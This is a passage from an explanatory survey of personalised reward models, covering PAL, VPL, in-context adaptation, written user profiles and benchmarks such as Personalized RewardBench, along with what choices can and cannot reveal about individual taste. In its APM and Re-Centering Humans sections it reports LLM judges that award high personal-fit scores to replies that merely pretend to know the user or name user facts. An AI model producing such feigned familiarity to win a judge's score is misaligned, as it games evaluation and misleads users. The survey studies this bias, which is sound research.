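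*PAL* learns ideal points for a few prototype users and treats each real user's ideal point as a mixture of them. If one prototype's ideal pace is 3 and another's is 9, a user who is half of each has an ideal pace of 6. For a new user, the system keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the proportions of the mixture. Before the new user has made any comparisons, the system can use the average of the known users.

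The prototypes also limit which tastes the system can represent. Any mixture of the ideal paces 3 and 9 lies between them, so for a reader whose ideal pace is 1, the system's closest estimate is 3, however many comparisons the reader makes. More varied prototypes would help only if the original users included people with such tastes.

In a second version of *PAL*, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so the model can represent a user who wants a short recipe but a long answer about a medical test. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of the rater-vector formula.

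### Inferring the vector in one step

Both *LoRe* and *PAL* have to fit new weights for each new person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a network to work out the vector directly from a person's choices. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), trains two networks together:

1. The encoder takes several comparisons by one person, including which response the person chose each time. It returns an average and a spread for each number in the rater vector, which together describe a range of plausible tastes.
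2. The system draws one vector z at random from that range.
3. The reward network takes z and a response, and returns a score.
4. Training adjusts both networks so that these scores predict other choices by the same person.

In symbols, training maximises

average of log P(choices | z) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder's range for this person and p, the prior, is a fixed range that is the same for everybody. KL measures how far apart the two are. The penalty keeps the encoder's estimate close to the prior unless the person's choices give a good reason to move it. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the only extra information VPL needs is which comparisons came from the same person.

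The encoder has to infer what a reader is like from their choices, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose every reader is like either Dana or Eli, and the two types are equally common. A new reader, Mia, chooses B over A. An Eli-like reader makes that choice with probability 0.71 and a Dana-like reader with probability 0.18, so the chance that Mia is like Eli rises from 50% to 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.18), or about 80%. If she makes the same choice on a second pair with the same differences in pace and depth, the chance rises to 94%.

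The choice of question matters too. If Mia compares C with D and chooses C, the chance that she is like Eli rises only from 50% to 51%, because both types usually choose C. VPL can use the encoder's uncertainty to select questions whose answers are likely to distinguish users. In a simulated navigation task, VPL performed as well with half as many questions when it selected them this way.

Poddar and colleagues also found that the learned rewards could be much larger for some users than for others. Rewards on different scales aren't comparable, which makes it harder to train one system to serve everybody. They solved this by replacing each raw reward with the response's average chance of being preferred to a sample of other responses, a number between 0 and 1.

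The VPL language experiments used simulated users, such as one who always prefers the more helpful response and another who always prefers the more honest one. New users also answered questions from a fixed survey. Real people are less consistent, and most would probably rather start chatting than fill in a survey first. To simulate careless answers, the researchers reversed some of the answers the encoder received. VPL still beat a pooled model when a quarter of the answers were reversed. When half were reversed, the answers contained no information about the user, and VPL did only as well as the pooled model.

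A system can use a rater vector to write responses as well as score them. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) infers a vector from a few comparisons and trains the language model to respond differently depending on the vector.

### Learning from other people's patterns

Some work from 2026 aims to get more out of a new user's few comparisons by learning in advance how users tend to differ. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted scores as *LoRe* but also learns where a new user's weights should start. During training, an inner loop adapts the shared starting weights to one user's few examples. An outer loop then measures how well the adapted weights work and adjusts the starting weights and the scoring functions to improve the results. The best starting weights are those that can be adapted to most users' tastes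 with only a few examples, and these may not be the average user's weights.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, argue that VPL infers each user in isolation, and that when feedback is sparse its vectors can stop carrying information about the user. In their method, each comparison gives an estimate of the user's position in a space of preferences, along with a variance that shows how uncertain the estimate is. The method combines these estimates and gives more weight to the more certain ones. If one comparison puts the user at 1 with variance 1 and another puts them at 0 with variance 4, the combined position is

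(1 × 1 + 0 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8,

and the combined variance is 1 / 1.25, also 0.8.

The space also contains several reference points shared by all users, each with its own scoring function. The nearer a user is to a reference point, the more that point's function counts in the user's reward. The reference points have variances too, which the distance takes into account. A new user needs only one pass through the network, with no fitting.

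The combined variance shrinks with every comparison, even when the comparisons conflict. If the estimates above had been 1 and −10, the variance would still have been 0.8. Someone with mixed tastes may end up between several reference points. To allow for this, the method moves the predicted probability towards 50% during training when the scoring functions in the user's mixture disagree about a pair. For a user halfway between Dana and Eli, the prediction for A would change from 57% to 56%. The adjustment never changes which response the user is predicted to prefer.

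### Putting the comparisons in the input

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) applies this to taste, using a model that takes a list of one person's comparisons and predicts which item in a new pair that person would choose. Because the model was trained on many people's lists, it can do this for someone new without storing or fitting anything for that person.

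They prove that a simplified version of the model will misjudge some people, even with unlimited examples. This version multiplies each difference in qualities by +1 or −1, depending on the person's choice, and averages the results. It then uses one fixed linear rule to convert the average into a prediction. But the average doesn't grow in proportion to the person's weights, because the share of choices that favour a quality can't exceed 100%. If stories differ by 1 point on a single quality, a weight of 1 gives an average of 0.46, a weight of 2 gives 0.76 and a weight of 4 gives 0.96. A rule that is correct for the weight of 1 would estimate the other two as about 1.6 and 2.1, so it would underestimate strong preferences.

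Sun and colleagues prove that a one-layer model with a fixed linear rule can't adapt correctly to new people from their choices alone. They conclude that more powerful models can't either, but their proof doesn't cover those models. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's weights from enough varied comparisons. The choices therefore contain enough information, and the simplified model fails because of how it uses them.

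Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. They use a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, then

difference in reward = ½ × (average choice / average time).

For Dana, the average choice between A and B is 0.82 − 0.18, or about 0.64, and the model gives an average time of 0.21 in its own units. Half the ratio of average choice to average time is 1.5, which equals A's lead in her reward. Eli's preference is weaker, so he takes slightly longer, 0.23 on average.

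In a study of 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks, using response times raised the accuracy of predictions for people left out of training from 63% to 71%, given 16 examples. For stories or long replies, the recorded time would also include reading, which could take longer than deciding. The proof that response times solve the problem averages over many people who share the same taste and answer the same questions, so it doesn't guarantee correct predictions from one person's single answer to each question.

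### A profile in words

The personal part of the system can also be ordinary text. A developer can give a language model a user's past comparisons and ask it to describe the user's taste, for example as "prefers fast-moving plots, tolerates thin characters, dislikes moralising endings". The developer then adds this description to the prompt of an LLM judge, which compares new stories on the user's behalf. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) builds prompts around personas of this kind.

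The judge's training already covers some of what "fast-moving" means, so a written profile can use knowledge that a small set of ratings could never provide. Users can also read and correct their profiles, which they can't do with a list of unlabelled numbers. A new user can write their own profile, or the language model can write one from a few of the user's comparisons. Stated values can be a poor guide to choices, as in PRISM, so it is safer to base the profile on choices, or at least to check it against them. A developer can hold back some of the user's comparisons and keep the profile only if it helps the judge predict them.

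A written profile is less precise than a vector. "Likes pace but also depth" fits both Dana and Eli, but doesn't show which story either would choose when the two qualities conflict. The LLM judge has to supply the missing weights, and judges weigh qualities differently, so the same profile could produce different verdicts. The language model may also fill gaps with a stereotype. If someone has chosen two stories about farming, it might describe them in the profile as a rural traditionalist, and the judge might then predict their taste in endings from that phrase.

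### What choices can't reveal

Even with unlimited comparisons, some things about a rater remain unknown. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, add a number s to the Bradley–Terry formula for how consistently a person follows their own preferences:

P(A beats B) = σ(s × (r(A) − r(B))).

Dana's weights of (1, 0.5) give A a lead of 1.5. If s is 1, she chooses A 82% of the time. If her weights were (2, 1) and s were 0.5, A's lead would be 3, but 0.5 × 3 is still 1.5, so she would still choose A 82% of the time. The same holds for every other pair of stories. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she follows mild preferences consistently or strong preferences carelessly. Repeating questions doesn't help, because she would contradict herself equally often in both cases.

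This matters when a developer compares or combines people, but not when they only want to predict Dana's choices, since both descriptions give the same predictions. Averaging Dana's original weights with Eli's gave a 57% chance of preferring A. Using (2, 1) for Dana instead makes the average (1.15, 1.25) and raises the chance to 74%. Neither reader's choices have changed, but Dana now counts for more in the average because of an assumption about how careful she is.

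All the methods above make some assumption of this kind, though often without stating it. *LoRe* requires each user's weights to add up to 1, which is partly a convention about scale. Liu and colleagues make s depend on information about the rater, such as age or expertise, and fix part of the formula in advance so that s and the rewards can be estimated separately. They also assume that everyone shares the same underlying rewards. As in Dawid and Skene's model, an editor whose taste is the opposite of the majority's then looks like a bad rater, because the editor gets a negative s, which they interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour.

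Slider ratings and response times both give some information about how strong a preference is. But some people use the ends of a slider more readily than others, and some are slower to decide, so the same rating or response time may not indicate equally strong preferences in two people.

### New people and unusual people

Recommender systems have long had to make predictions for new users. When a user hasn't rated anything, the system usually predicts that they will like whatever most people like. Once they have rated some items, it can use the ratings of people with similar tastes, which quickly improves its predictions, at least for users whose tastes resemble many other people's.

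Suppose that 90% of known readers are like Dana and 10% are like Eli. Mia is in fact like Eli, so her true chance of preferring A to B is 29%. The system doesn't know this and watches her choose between pairs that differ in the same way as A and B. If she picks the slower, deeper story every time, its predictions change as follows:

| Comparisons so far | Predicted chance that Mia prefers A |
|---|---|
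| 0 | 76% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 31% |

A reader like Dana gets a good prediction immediately, since 76% is close to her true 82%. Mia's prediction is on the wrong side of 50% until her second comparison. She also picked the deeper story three times in a row, which a reader with her taste would do only 36% of the time. With more typical choices, the system would take longer to learn her taste.

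After one comparison, a label such as "Mia would like this" mainly reflects what other readers like. A more accurate label would be "Most readers would like this, and we don't know much about Mia yet". VPL and the method of Lee and colleagues both estimate the uncertainty about a user's preferences, so a developer could use those estimates to decide when a verdict is personal enough to label with the user's name.

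Mia's case is fairly easy because the system's training data already includes some people like her. But a reader who dislikes fast stories might have weights of (−1, 1.5) and would choose A only 3% of the time. If the system can represent people only as mixtures of Dana and Eli, it will never predict a probability below 29% for that choice. More comparisons from this reader can't correct that, so the developer would have to retrain the shared part of the system on data that includes similar readers.

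Sharing a model across raters can also reduce the differences it predicts between them, even for raters in its training data. Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, compared five designs for predicting how individual raters judge the quality of arguments. In one dataset, raters had between 85 and 739 training labels each. A model with a rater vector and a shared text encoder had the best average score, but it predicted almost the same label for every rater. For raters with few labels, it still did much better than separate models.

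For example, five people rated how concrete the phrase "bike lane blocked by parked cars" was. One said low, two said medium and two said high. The model with the shared encoder predicted medium for all five, while a design with a separate text encoder for each rater got four of the five right. The second design also preserved more of the disagreement overall, but it scored lower on the dataset where some raters had few labels. It also needs a separate language model for each rater, which is hardly practical for thousands of people. Heinisch and colleagues chose the phrase as an illustration, so the example doesn't show how common such results are.

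A good average score doesn't show whether a model has learned individual tastes or only found a better compromise between them. A developer can learn more by looking separately at the raters who differ most from the majority, and by checking whether the model's predictions vary as much from person to person as the real ratings do.

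## How accurately can a model predict one person's taste?

A model can predict someone's ratings fairly well without having learned anything about that person, because some items please almost everybody. An accuracy figure therefore means little until we compare it with what simpler methods achieve. Four comparisons are useful:

- Chance. Guessing between two items is right half the time, and guessing among three answers is right a third of the time. For ratings in points, the nearest equivalent is to give every item the person's own average rating.
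- The average of other people. This has to leave out the person being predicted. Predicting 3.4 for all five readers of the invented story gave an error of 1.52, but each reader's own rating had helped to make the 3.4. Predicting each reader from the other four raises the error to 1.90.
- Another human's guess. Without a model, people would rely on a friend or a bookseller who knows what they like.
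- The person's own later rating. People don't repeat themselves exactly, so even a perfect model of someone's taste would miss some of their ratings.

### Thirty people, 300 photographs and an interview

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, made the last three comparisons in one experiment. Thirty people in their twenties, 25 of them men, rated 300 photographs of people, animals, scenes, buildings and plants from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The researchers set aside 45 photographs for testing and built a model of each person from the other 255:

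1. They took a neural network that predicts the average rating of a photograph and adjusted it to fit the person's own ratings.
2. A language model interviewed the person in a text chat. It asked 35 questions about the subjects and stories they liked in pictures, whether an image had ever given them goosebumps, and what they liked and disliked in general.
3. A language model looked at the interview notes and at photographs whose ratings a simple model had predicted badly. It then proposed further qualities that might matter to this person, and described each one in words.
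4. Another language model scored how well each description fitted each photograph.
5. A final statistical model combined these scores with the neural network's prediction.

The full system had a mean absolute error of 0.549, compared with 0.561 for the neural network alone. The difference is statistically significant, and the full system did better for 70% of the participants, but the difference is 0.012 points on a scale whose smallest step is 0.5.

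The gain was larger for the photographs people liked best. The error fell by an average of 21% on the 59 test ratings of 5, out of 1,350 ratings in all. That could be valuable, since people mostly want recommendations of things they will love, but nobody knows in advance which photographs a person will rate 5. A system that just made higher predictions would also do better on the 5s, but worse on the rest. Here the overall error fell slightly too, so the system did more than shift its predictions upwards.

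The interview seems to have contributed very little. Abe and colleagues call it crucial because the system's advantage over the neural network was significant only with the interview data. But the error without the interview was 0.552, only 0.003 higher. The researchers tried ten versions of the system, and seven did significantly worse than the neural network alone. They chose the final version for its ability to handle nonlinear relationships, but it also had the lowest error of the ten, so its advantage may shrink with new people.

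### Why the human guessers did badly

Each participant also tried to predict the ratings of five others. The guessers saw the other person's 255 ratings and a summary of their interview, described that person's taste in their own words, and then predicted the 45 test ratings with no time limit. On average they did worse than every other method, including the average rating of the remaining 29 participants. The table compares each method with the best of the five guessers for each person:

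| Method | People (out of 30) for whom it beat the best human guesser |
|---|---|
| Full system | 22 |
| Neural network alone | 22 |
| GPT-5, given 12 of the person's ratings | 16 |
| The person's own later rating | 14 |
| Average of the other 29 participants | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given 12 of the person's ratings | 5 |

This comparison favors the humans, because the researchers could identify the best guesser only after seeing the results. The main result puts them at a disadvantage, because it averages the five guessers' errors. Averaging their guesses first would have let some of their mistakes cancel out. The error of an averaged guess is never larger than the average error of the separate guesses, and it is usually smaller. So one stranger with 255 examples predicts poorly, but averaging five strangers' guesses might work noticeably better.

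Abe and colleagues also report that the guessers erred towards their own tastes. For each photograph, they subtracted the other person's rating from both the guess and the guesser's own rating. The two differences were positively correlated in all but one case.

People probably do project their tastes onto others, but this test would give a positive correlation even if they didn't, because it subtracts the other person's rating from both the guess and the guesser's own rating before comparing them. Suppose a guesser answers 3 for every photograph. Where the other person gave a 5, the guess is too low, and the guesser's own rating will usually be below 5 too. Where the other person gave a 1, the guess is too high, and the guesser's own rating will usually be above 1. If the two people's tastes are unrelated and equally varied, the correlation is about 0.71, although the guesser's own taste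 played no part in the guesses. A better test would compare several people's guesses of the same person's rating of the same photograph, and check whether those who liked the photograph more guessed higher.

### Does the system know people better than they know themselves?

At least two weeks after the first session, the participants rated the 45 test photographs again. On average, their new ratings were further from their original ratings than the system's predictions were. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person can later.

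Comparing a system's prediction error with a person's own inconsistency favours the system because, as in the earlier variance example, the gap between two ratings of the same item includes passing variation in the person's judgement twice, while the gap between a prediction and a rating includes it only once.

Suppose that a person's ratings of a photograph vary around their usual rating in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Here is how well four methods would predict the original rating:

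| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| The person's usual rating, known perfectly | 0.40 |
| The average of two later ratings | 0.49 |
| A system that misses the usual rating by 0.38 on average | 0.55 |
| One later rating | 0.56 |

The system predicts a person's earlier rating of a photograph better than one later rating by the same person does, but not as well as two later ratings combined. This shows that a single rating is a noisy record of someone's taste, and that a system trained on 255 ratings can smooth out some of the noise. It doesn't show that the system can predict people's ratings better than they could themselves, because the participants weren't trying to predict their earlier ratings, only to say what they thought of the photographs that day.

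The conditions also helped the system. It learned from ratings that people made in the same session as the original test ratings, so if someone rated generously that day, its predictions would be higher too. Participants made the later ratings in a session where they also predicted strangers' ratings, which could have changed how they used the scale.

The repeat ratings still help estimate how much predictions could improve. If the variation follows a bell curve, a perfect prediction would have an average error equal to the average gap between a person's two ratings of the same item, divided by √2. The gap in this experiment was larger than the neural network's error of about 0.56, so even a perfect prediction would probably miss by about 0.4. On that estimate, most of the system's error of 0.549 was noise that no model could have predicted. The minimum error would be lower if people's tastes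 really changed between sessions.

The participants also saw nine photographs at a time, arranged in the order each predictor had given them, and picked the three orders closest to their own taste. On average, they preferred all the AI predictors to the human guessers, but their ranking of the AI predictors differed from the ranking by prediction error. The researchers suggest that people may have focused on a few particular photographs. A system with a slightly lower average error might therefore not feel more personal to its user.

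### Gains over a general model

Few users will rate 255 photographs. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) tested predictions from much less information. They collected about 70,000 ratings of some 5,000 AI-generated images, around 15 people per image. Their model takes a few images rated by a new user and finds people in the training data who liked similar ones. It then blends those people's rater vectors and adds the user's demographic details.

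The researchers tested the personal model on 27 people who weren't in the training data. In 66.3% of image pairs, it picked the image the person had rated higher, compared with 64.3% for the best general model, which makes the same prediction for everyone. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.45 for the personal model and 0.40 for the general one.

Even this small gain may not come entirely from personalisation. Unlike the general model, the personal model had trained on other ratings from the same dataset, so it had learned what this group of raters tended to like and how they used the scale. It was also slightly better at predicting the average rating, which requires no knowledge of any individual. Training the same model on the same data with and without information about the user would give a clearer comparison. In a user study, people preferred images optimised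 for them to images optimised for somebody else, which is more direct support for personalisation.

Averages can suit some people better than others, so personalisation could help some people more. Many phones already apply the same standard for everyone when they take a picture. Goree's *When Algorithms Approach Subjective Problems, Who Are They Correct For?* describes how a recent phone may record a short video each time the user presses the button and keep the frame that scores best on a few simple measures.

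*Correct for Whom?*, by Goree, Khoo and Crandall, tests how well published scores for photographs match other people's choices, using predictions drawn from a philosophical dispute. Kant held that people disagree about beauty because of their personal interests, and would agree if they set these aside. Feminist critics reply that supposedly neutral standards tend to reflect the taste of people who already have cultural authority. If Kant is right, average scores should suit everyone about equally well, and facts about people and pictures should explain the exceptions. If the critics are right, the scores should suit some people better than others, for reasons that are hard to pin down.

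The 165 participants each compared 100 pairs of photographs. For each pair, they chose the photograph they enjoyed more, or said that they liked both, liked neither or found the two too different to compare. The researchers combined these last three answers into one label, leaving three labels in total, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The published scores correctly predicted 42.7% of the choices on average. Accuracy for individual participants ranged from 28.75% to 57.5%, and was worse than guessing for 12 of them.

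Goree and colleagues conclude that the published scores represent some people's tastes much better than others'. But the percentages appear to rest on only 80 choices per person, so each has a standard error of about 5.5 points. Even if the scores suited all 165 people equally well, we would expect the lowest and highest results to be around 28% and 57%. A neural network with almost the same average accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across participants, which falls to about 3.4 points after removing the variation due to chance. The scores probably do suit some people better than others, but by much less than the range of results suggests.

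Their result for personalisation is stronger. The researchers adjusted the neural network to each person using 20 of that person's choices, then tested it on the other 80. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the standard deviation across people rose from 6.5 points to 12.9, far too much to be chance. Personalisation helped some people and harmed others by about as much, so the nearly unchanged average hid many people whose predictions got worse. The method dates from 2017, and current ones may work better with 20 examples.

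Age, gender, race, education, first language, and the photographs' visual qualities and content together explained only 2.3% of the variation in whether the published scores matched a choice. None of the demographic factors was significant. This fits the critics' prediction, but it doesn't prove that taste is unrelated to these factors, because single choices are noisy, which would keep the figure low anyway, and most of the participants came from one university's mailing list. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (Chen, Strafforello and colleagues, 2025) did find that education was an important factor in aesthetic differences.

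Goree and colleagues advise against judging personal models by their scores on a standard dataset, because those scores depend on who labelled it. They recommend studying the people a system will serve. A later paper, *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application* (Goree, Domingo and Crandall, 2025), develops an evaluation approach based on a camera app.

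### What a score of 75.94% measures

In the best-known kind of test for written replies, a reward model has to pick the reply that a particular user would prefer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, with 2,830 questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each question comes from a different user and has a list of about five points that the user wanted an answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two replies to each question, a "chosen" reply for which it received the list and followed it, and a "rejected" reply that avoided the points on the list.

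Gemini 3 Flash got the highest score, 75.94%, on the lifestyle questions. Across all three subjects it was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ma and colleagues conclude that current models struggle with personalisation.

But the models in the main test saw only the question and the two replies when judging which reply was better. Ma and colleagues left out the users' profiles, which consist of their earlier posts, because ordinary reward models aren't trained to use them. Without a profile, a model can't predict an individual's taste, however capable it is. It can only pick the reply that most people would prefer, which was also the reply written for the user 75.94% of the time. For example, one user wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which a sensible answer to their question would probably include anyway.

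The chosen replies also seem to have been better in general. Ma and colleagues say that the two replies differ only in how well they suit the user, but their own human raters scored the chosen replies 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. The gaps in relevance were similar. The gap was much larger for how well the replies covered the user's list, where the chosen replies scored about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. But a judge that knows nothing about the user can still use the smaller gaps in helpfulness and relevance. Style also helped somewhat, as a simple classifier that saw only how often each reply used common words such as "the" and "of" was correct up to 65% of the time.

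When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's list of points, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. So the model could apply a user's criteria almost perfectly once it had them, but working them out was difficult. This result is partly due to the test's design, because it is fairly easy to check a reply against the instructions used to write it. Real preferences can also include things that a user never thinks to list.

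Adding the user's earlier posts to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the posts into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original score. This suggests that the posts contain useful information about the user, but that a reward model cannot extract it without this extra step.

Ma and colleagues also tested three of the personal methods described earlier. With an 8-billion-parameter language model and the user's profile, VPL scored 63% to 71% depending on the subject, SynthesizeMe 59% to 61%, and PAL 52% to 57%. An ordinary reward model built on a smaller language model, without the profile, scored 69% to 71%.

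These scores are weak evidence of how well the three methods work under the conditions they were designed for. Each user in the benchmark has only one question, so there were no earlier comparisons to learn that person's taste from. The researchers had to adapt the methods. For instance, they had PAL estimate a user's mixture of prototypes from five recent posts instead of the user's choices. They also trained the models on data from a different set of people.

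A benchmark can still be useful if reward models that score well on it lead to better personalised replies. To test this, Ma and colleagues used six reward models either to select the best of 16 replies or to train a small language model. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the resulting replies was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Both figures were higher than those for two older benchmarks, but with only six models they could easily be due to chance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score came second in both tests.

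No user compared the two replies in this benchmark. The scores measure how well models identify a reply that covers certain points, so 75.94% shouldn't be read as AI's accuracy at predicting a person's taste.

### Telling personal fit from general quality

A developer who lacks users' own verdicts may ask an LLM judge whether a reply suits someone. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested whether such a judge can tell personal replies from replies that are merely good. They generated replies to 100 prompts in four ways, none of which used any information about a user. The judge then rated the replies out of 10:

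| How the reply was written | Overall quality | Personal fit, with no user described | Personal fit, with random user traits described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no special instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 |
| Much smaller model, no special instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 |
| Large model, told to write as if it knew the user well | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 |
| Large model, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 |

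The large model scored higher than the small one for personal fit, although neither had anything to personalise with. The judge was therefore giving credit for general quality. Pretending to know the user raised the score for fit from 1.90 to 8.89, even though it lowered the score for quality. The judge had no description of the user, so it could only assess whether a reply sounded personal. When the judge did have a list of traits to check against, pretending raised the score by only 12.5%, but this result is more worrying because the score should not have risen at all.

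Spohn and colleagues designed a benchmark in which this kind of bias cancels out. Each simulated user has a trait that shows in how they write, such as enthusiasm, and a hidden preference about replies, such as wanting them to be persuasive. The researchers link traits to preferences at random, so enthusiastic users might want persuasive replies in one run and want to avoid them in another. If the judge always gives persuasive replies two extra points, those points count in favour of a reply in half the runs and against it in the other half, so they average to zero. A system that ignores the user therefore has an expected score of zero, and any reliable gain above that must come from information about the user.

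The best system used a classifier to guess the user's preference from their messages, then instructed a language model to write accordingly. After training on 4,000 simulated users, it beat an unpersonalized reply in about 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. With four messages from each user instead of two, that rose to about 69%. Telling the language model the user's true preference gave about 74%, so the unpersonalized reply still won about a quarter of the time. Many prompts, such as short factual questions, leave little room for style.

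The random links make the test fair but artificial. The way a real person writes may be a clue to what they like to read, and this benchmark deliberately removes any such clue. Its results show that a system can learn an arbitrary connection from thousands of other users, but they don't measure how accurately it would predict a real person's taste.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used a language model to extract facts about real chatbot users from their conversations. The model's most common mistake was to overgeneralise, as when it concluded from one translation request that a user was learning French. Language models then judged which facts should affect the answer to a new prompt. They marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, while human annotators marked about 20%. For a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music,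 one model marked the fact that the user was creative as relevant.

Five language models each wrote a generic reply and a personal one, which used only facts about the user that most annotators had considered relevant. Three annotators compared the replies on a five-point scale, with 3 as neutral. In 54.6% of cases they rated the personal reply no better than the generic one. Their average rating was 3.18, while the five LLM judges gave averages between 3.41 and 4.02. Several judges gave higher scores to replies that openly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators showed almost no such preference.

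The correlation between the judges' ratings and the annotators' average ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the human ratings, and these reached only about 0.3. Disagreement between the annotators limits how high these correlations can be, and their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.325 with one another. If we treat the three annotators as interchangeable, we can estimate that a fourth annotator's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the first three, and that a perfect prediction of their shared view would reach about 0.77. The reward models therefore did somewhat worse than another person would have, and much worse than the best possible model. The data covered only 80 items, which is very little to train on.

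None of the annotators was the user the model had written the reply for, so they were guessing what would suit a stranger. The guessers in the photograph experiment were bad at this even after studying 255 of the other person's ratings. A reward model could match the annotators perfectly and still choose replies that the users would dislike. Zhang and colleagues say that, ideally, the person a reply is meant for should judge it.

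## Can a group's judgement stand in for its members'?

When a system has none of a user's own ratings, a developer may fall back on a group the user belongs to, such as women, people over 55 or the members of a horror forum. "What the group thinks" can mean at least three things:

- The average. Each member judges the item privately, and somebody combines the results.
- A norm. Members hold one another to a standard, whatever they enjoy in private.
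- A considered verdict. This is what the members would conclude if they discussed the item.

Suppose five members of a horror forum privately rate their enjoyment of a new story at 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2. The average is 4, so the forum likes it. But the story turns out to be a dream, and the forum has a rule against dream endings. All five would tell the author off, including the two who gave the story a 5. When they discuss it, one member points out that the opening line gives the dream away, so the ending doesn't trick readers in the way the rule is meant to prevent. Another recognises the plot from an old film, and everyone settles on a 3. Depending on what the developer asks, the forum's judgement is that the story is good, that it breaks the rules, or that it is acceptable but unoriginal.

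Private ratings show only the average of members' opinions. To learn the group's norm, a developer could ask members what they would criticise in someone else's story, or look at what the moderators remove. The verdict a group would reach after discussion is the hardest to predict, because nobody can check the prediction without holding that discussion, and the result may depend on who speaks first.

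Most research uses the group's average, which can predict a member's judgement better than another member's judgement does. For the five readers of the story in the first section, predicting each reader from the average of the other four gave an error of 1.90, compared with 2.2 when predicting from one other reader chosen at random. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, found the same pattern in beauty ratings of 347 images. Two people's ratings of an image differed more, on average, than one person's rating differed from the group's mean. Ratings from three language models were also closer to a person's rating than another person's was. A system can therefore predict someone's ratings better than another person can just by being close to the average.

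Two groups can have the same average rating even when the ratings within each group are spread very differently. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both averages are 2.5, but "women find this mildly offensive" would describe at most one of the four women.

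### What a social position lets people notice

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed in the 1970s and 1980s, holds that people's social position affects what they can know. Donna Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from a particular position, and criticised the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere. Sandra Harding argued that research should start from the lives of marginalised people, because their position can expose assumptions that more powerful people take for granted.

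*Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) applies this concern to data labelling and calls for dataset makers to account for annotators' individual and collective identities. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, address the same issue for crowdsourced labels. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that lived experience shapes both how annotators interpret an item and which values they prioritise. *Position* (2026) accepts that this remedy makes labels more useful in the context they reflect but suitable for fewer other uses.

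Disagreements over interpretation and disagreements over values call for different remedies. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites a study of gang-related tweets in which people who knew the community's language made better-informed judgements than annotators who didn't. It also cites a study in which annotators were less likely to call a text offensive after learning that it was in African-American English. In that case, outsiders lacked information that someone could simply give them. If outsiders understand an insult but mind it less, explaining it won't resolve the disagreement.

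Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a group should judge statements that may harm it, partly because they have the most relevant experience and partly because they are the people who would be harmed. The second reason would still apply even if outsiders noticed just as much.

The main objection is that this makes groups look uniform. A developer who asks three Black annotators about a comment and records "offensive to Black people" is treating three people's opinions as those of millions. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was no higher than 0.44 within any of the groups used for training, so members of the same group often disagreed. Standpoint theorists can answer this objection, since they usually hold that people achieve a standpoint by reflecting on their situation, often together, and don't acquire one automatically by belonging to a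 group. A standpoint in this sense is more like the considered verdict than the average. This answer doesn't help the developer much, because a ticked box on a form shows only that an annotator belongs to a group.

A real difference between groups can also be a poor guide to any one member's ratings. Suppose two groups' average ratings of a comment differ by half a point, while ratings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2. With 100 people from each group, the gap has a standard error of about 0.17, so researchers would see it clearly. Yet a random member of the group with the lower average would rate the comment higher than a random member of the other group about 38% of the time, and group membership would explain only about 4% of the variance in ratings.

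### Predicting a person from their demographics

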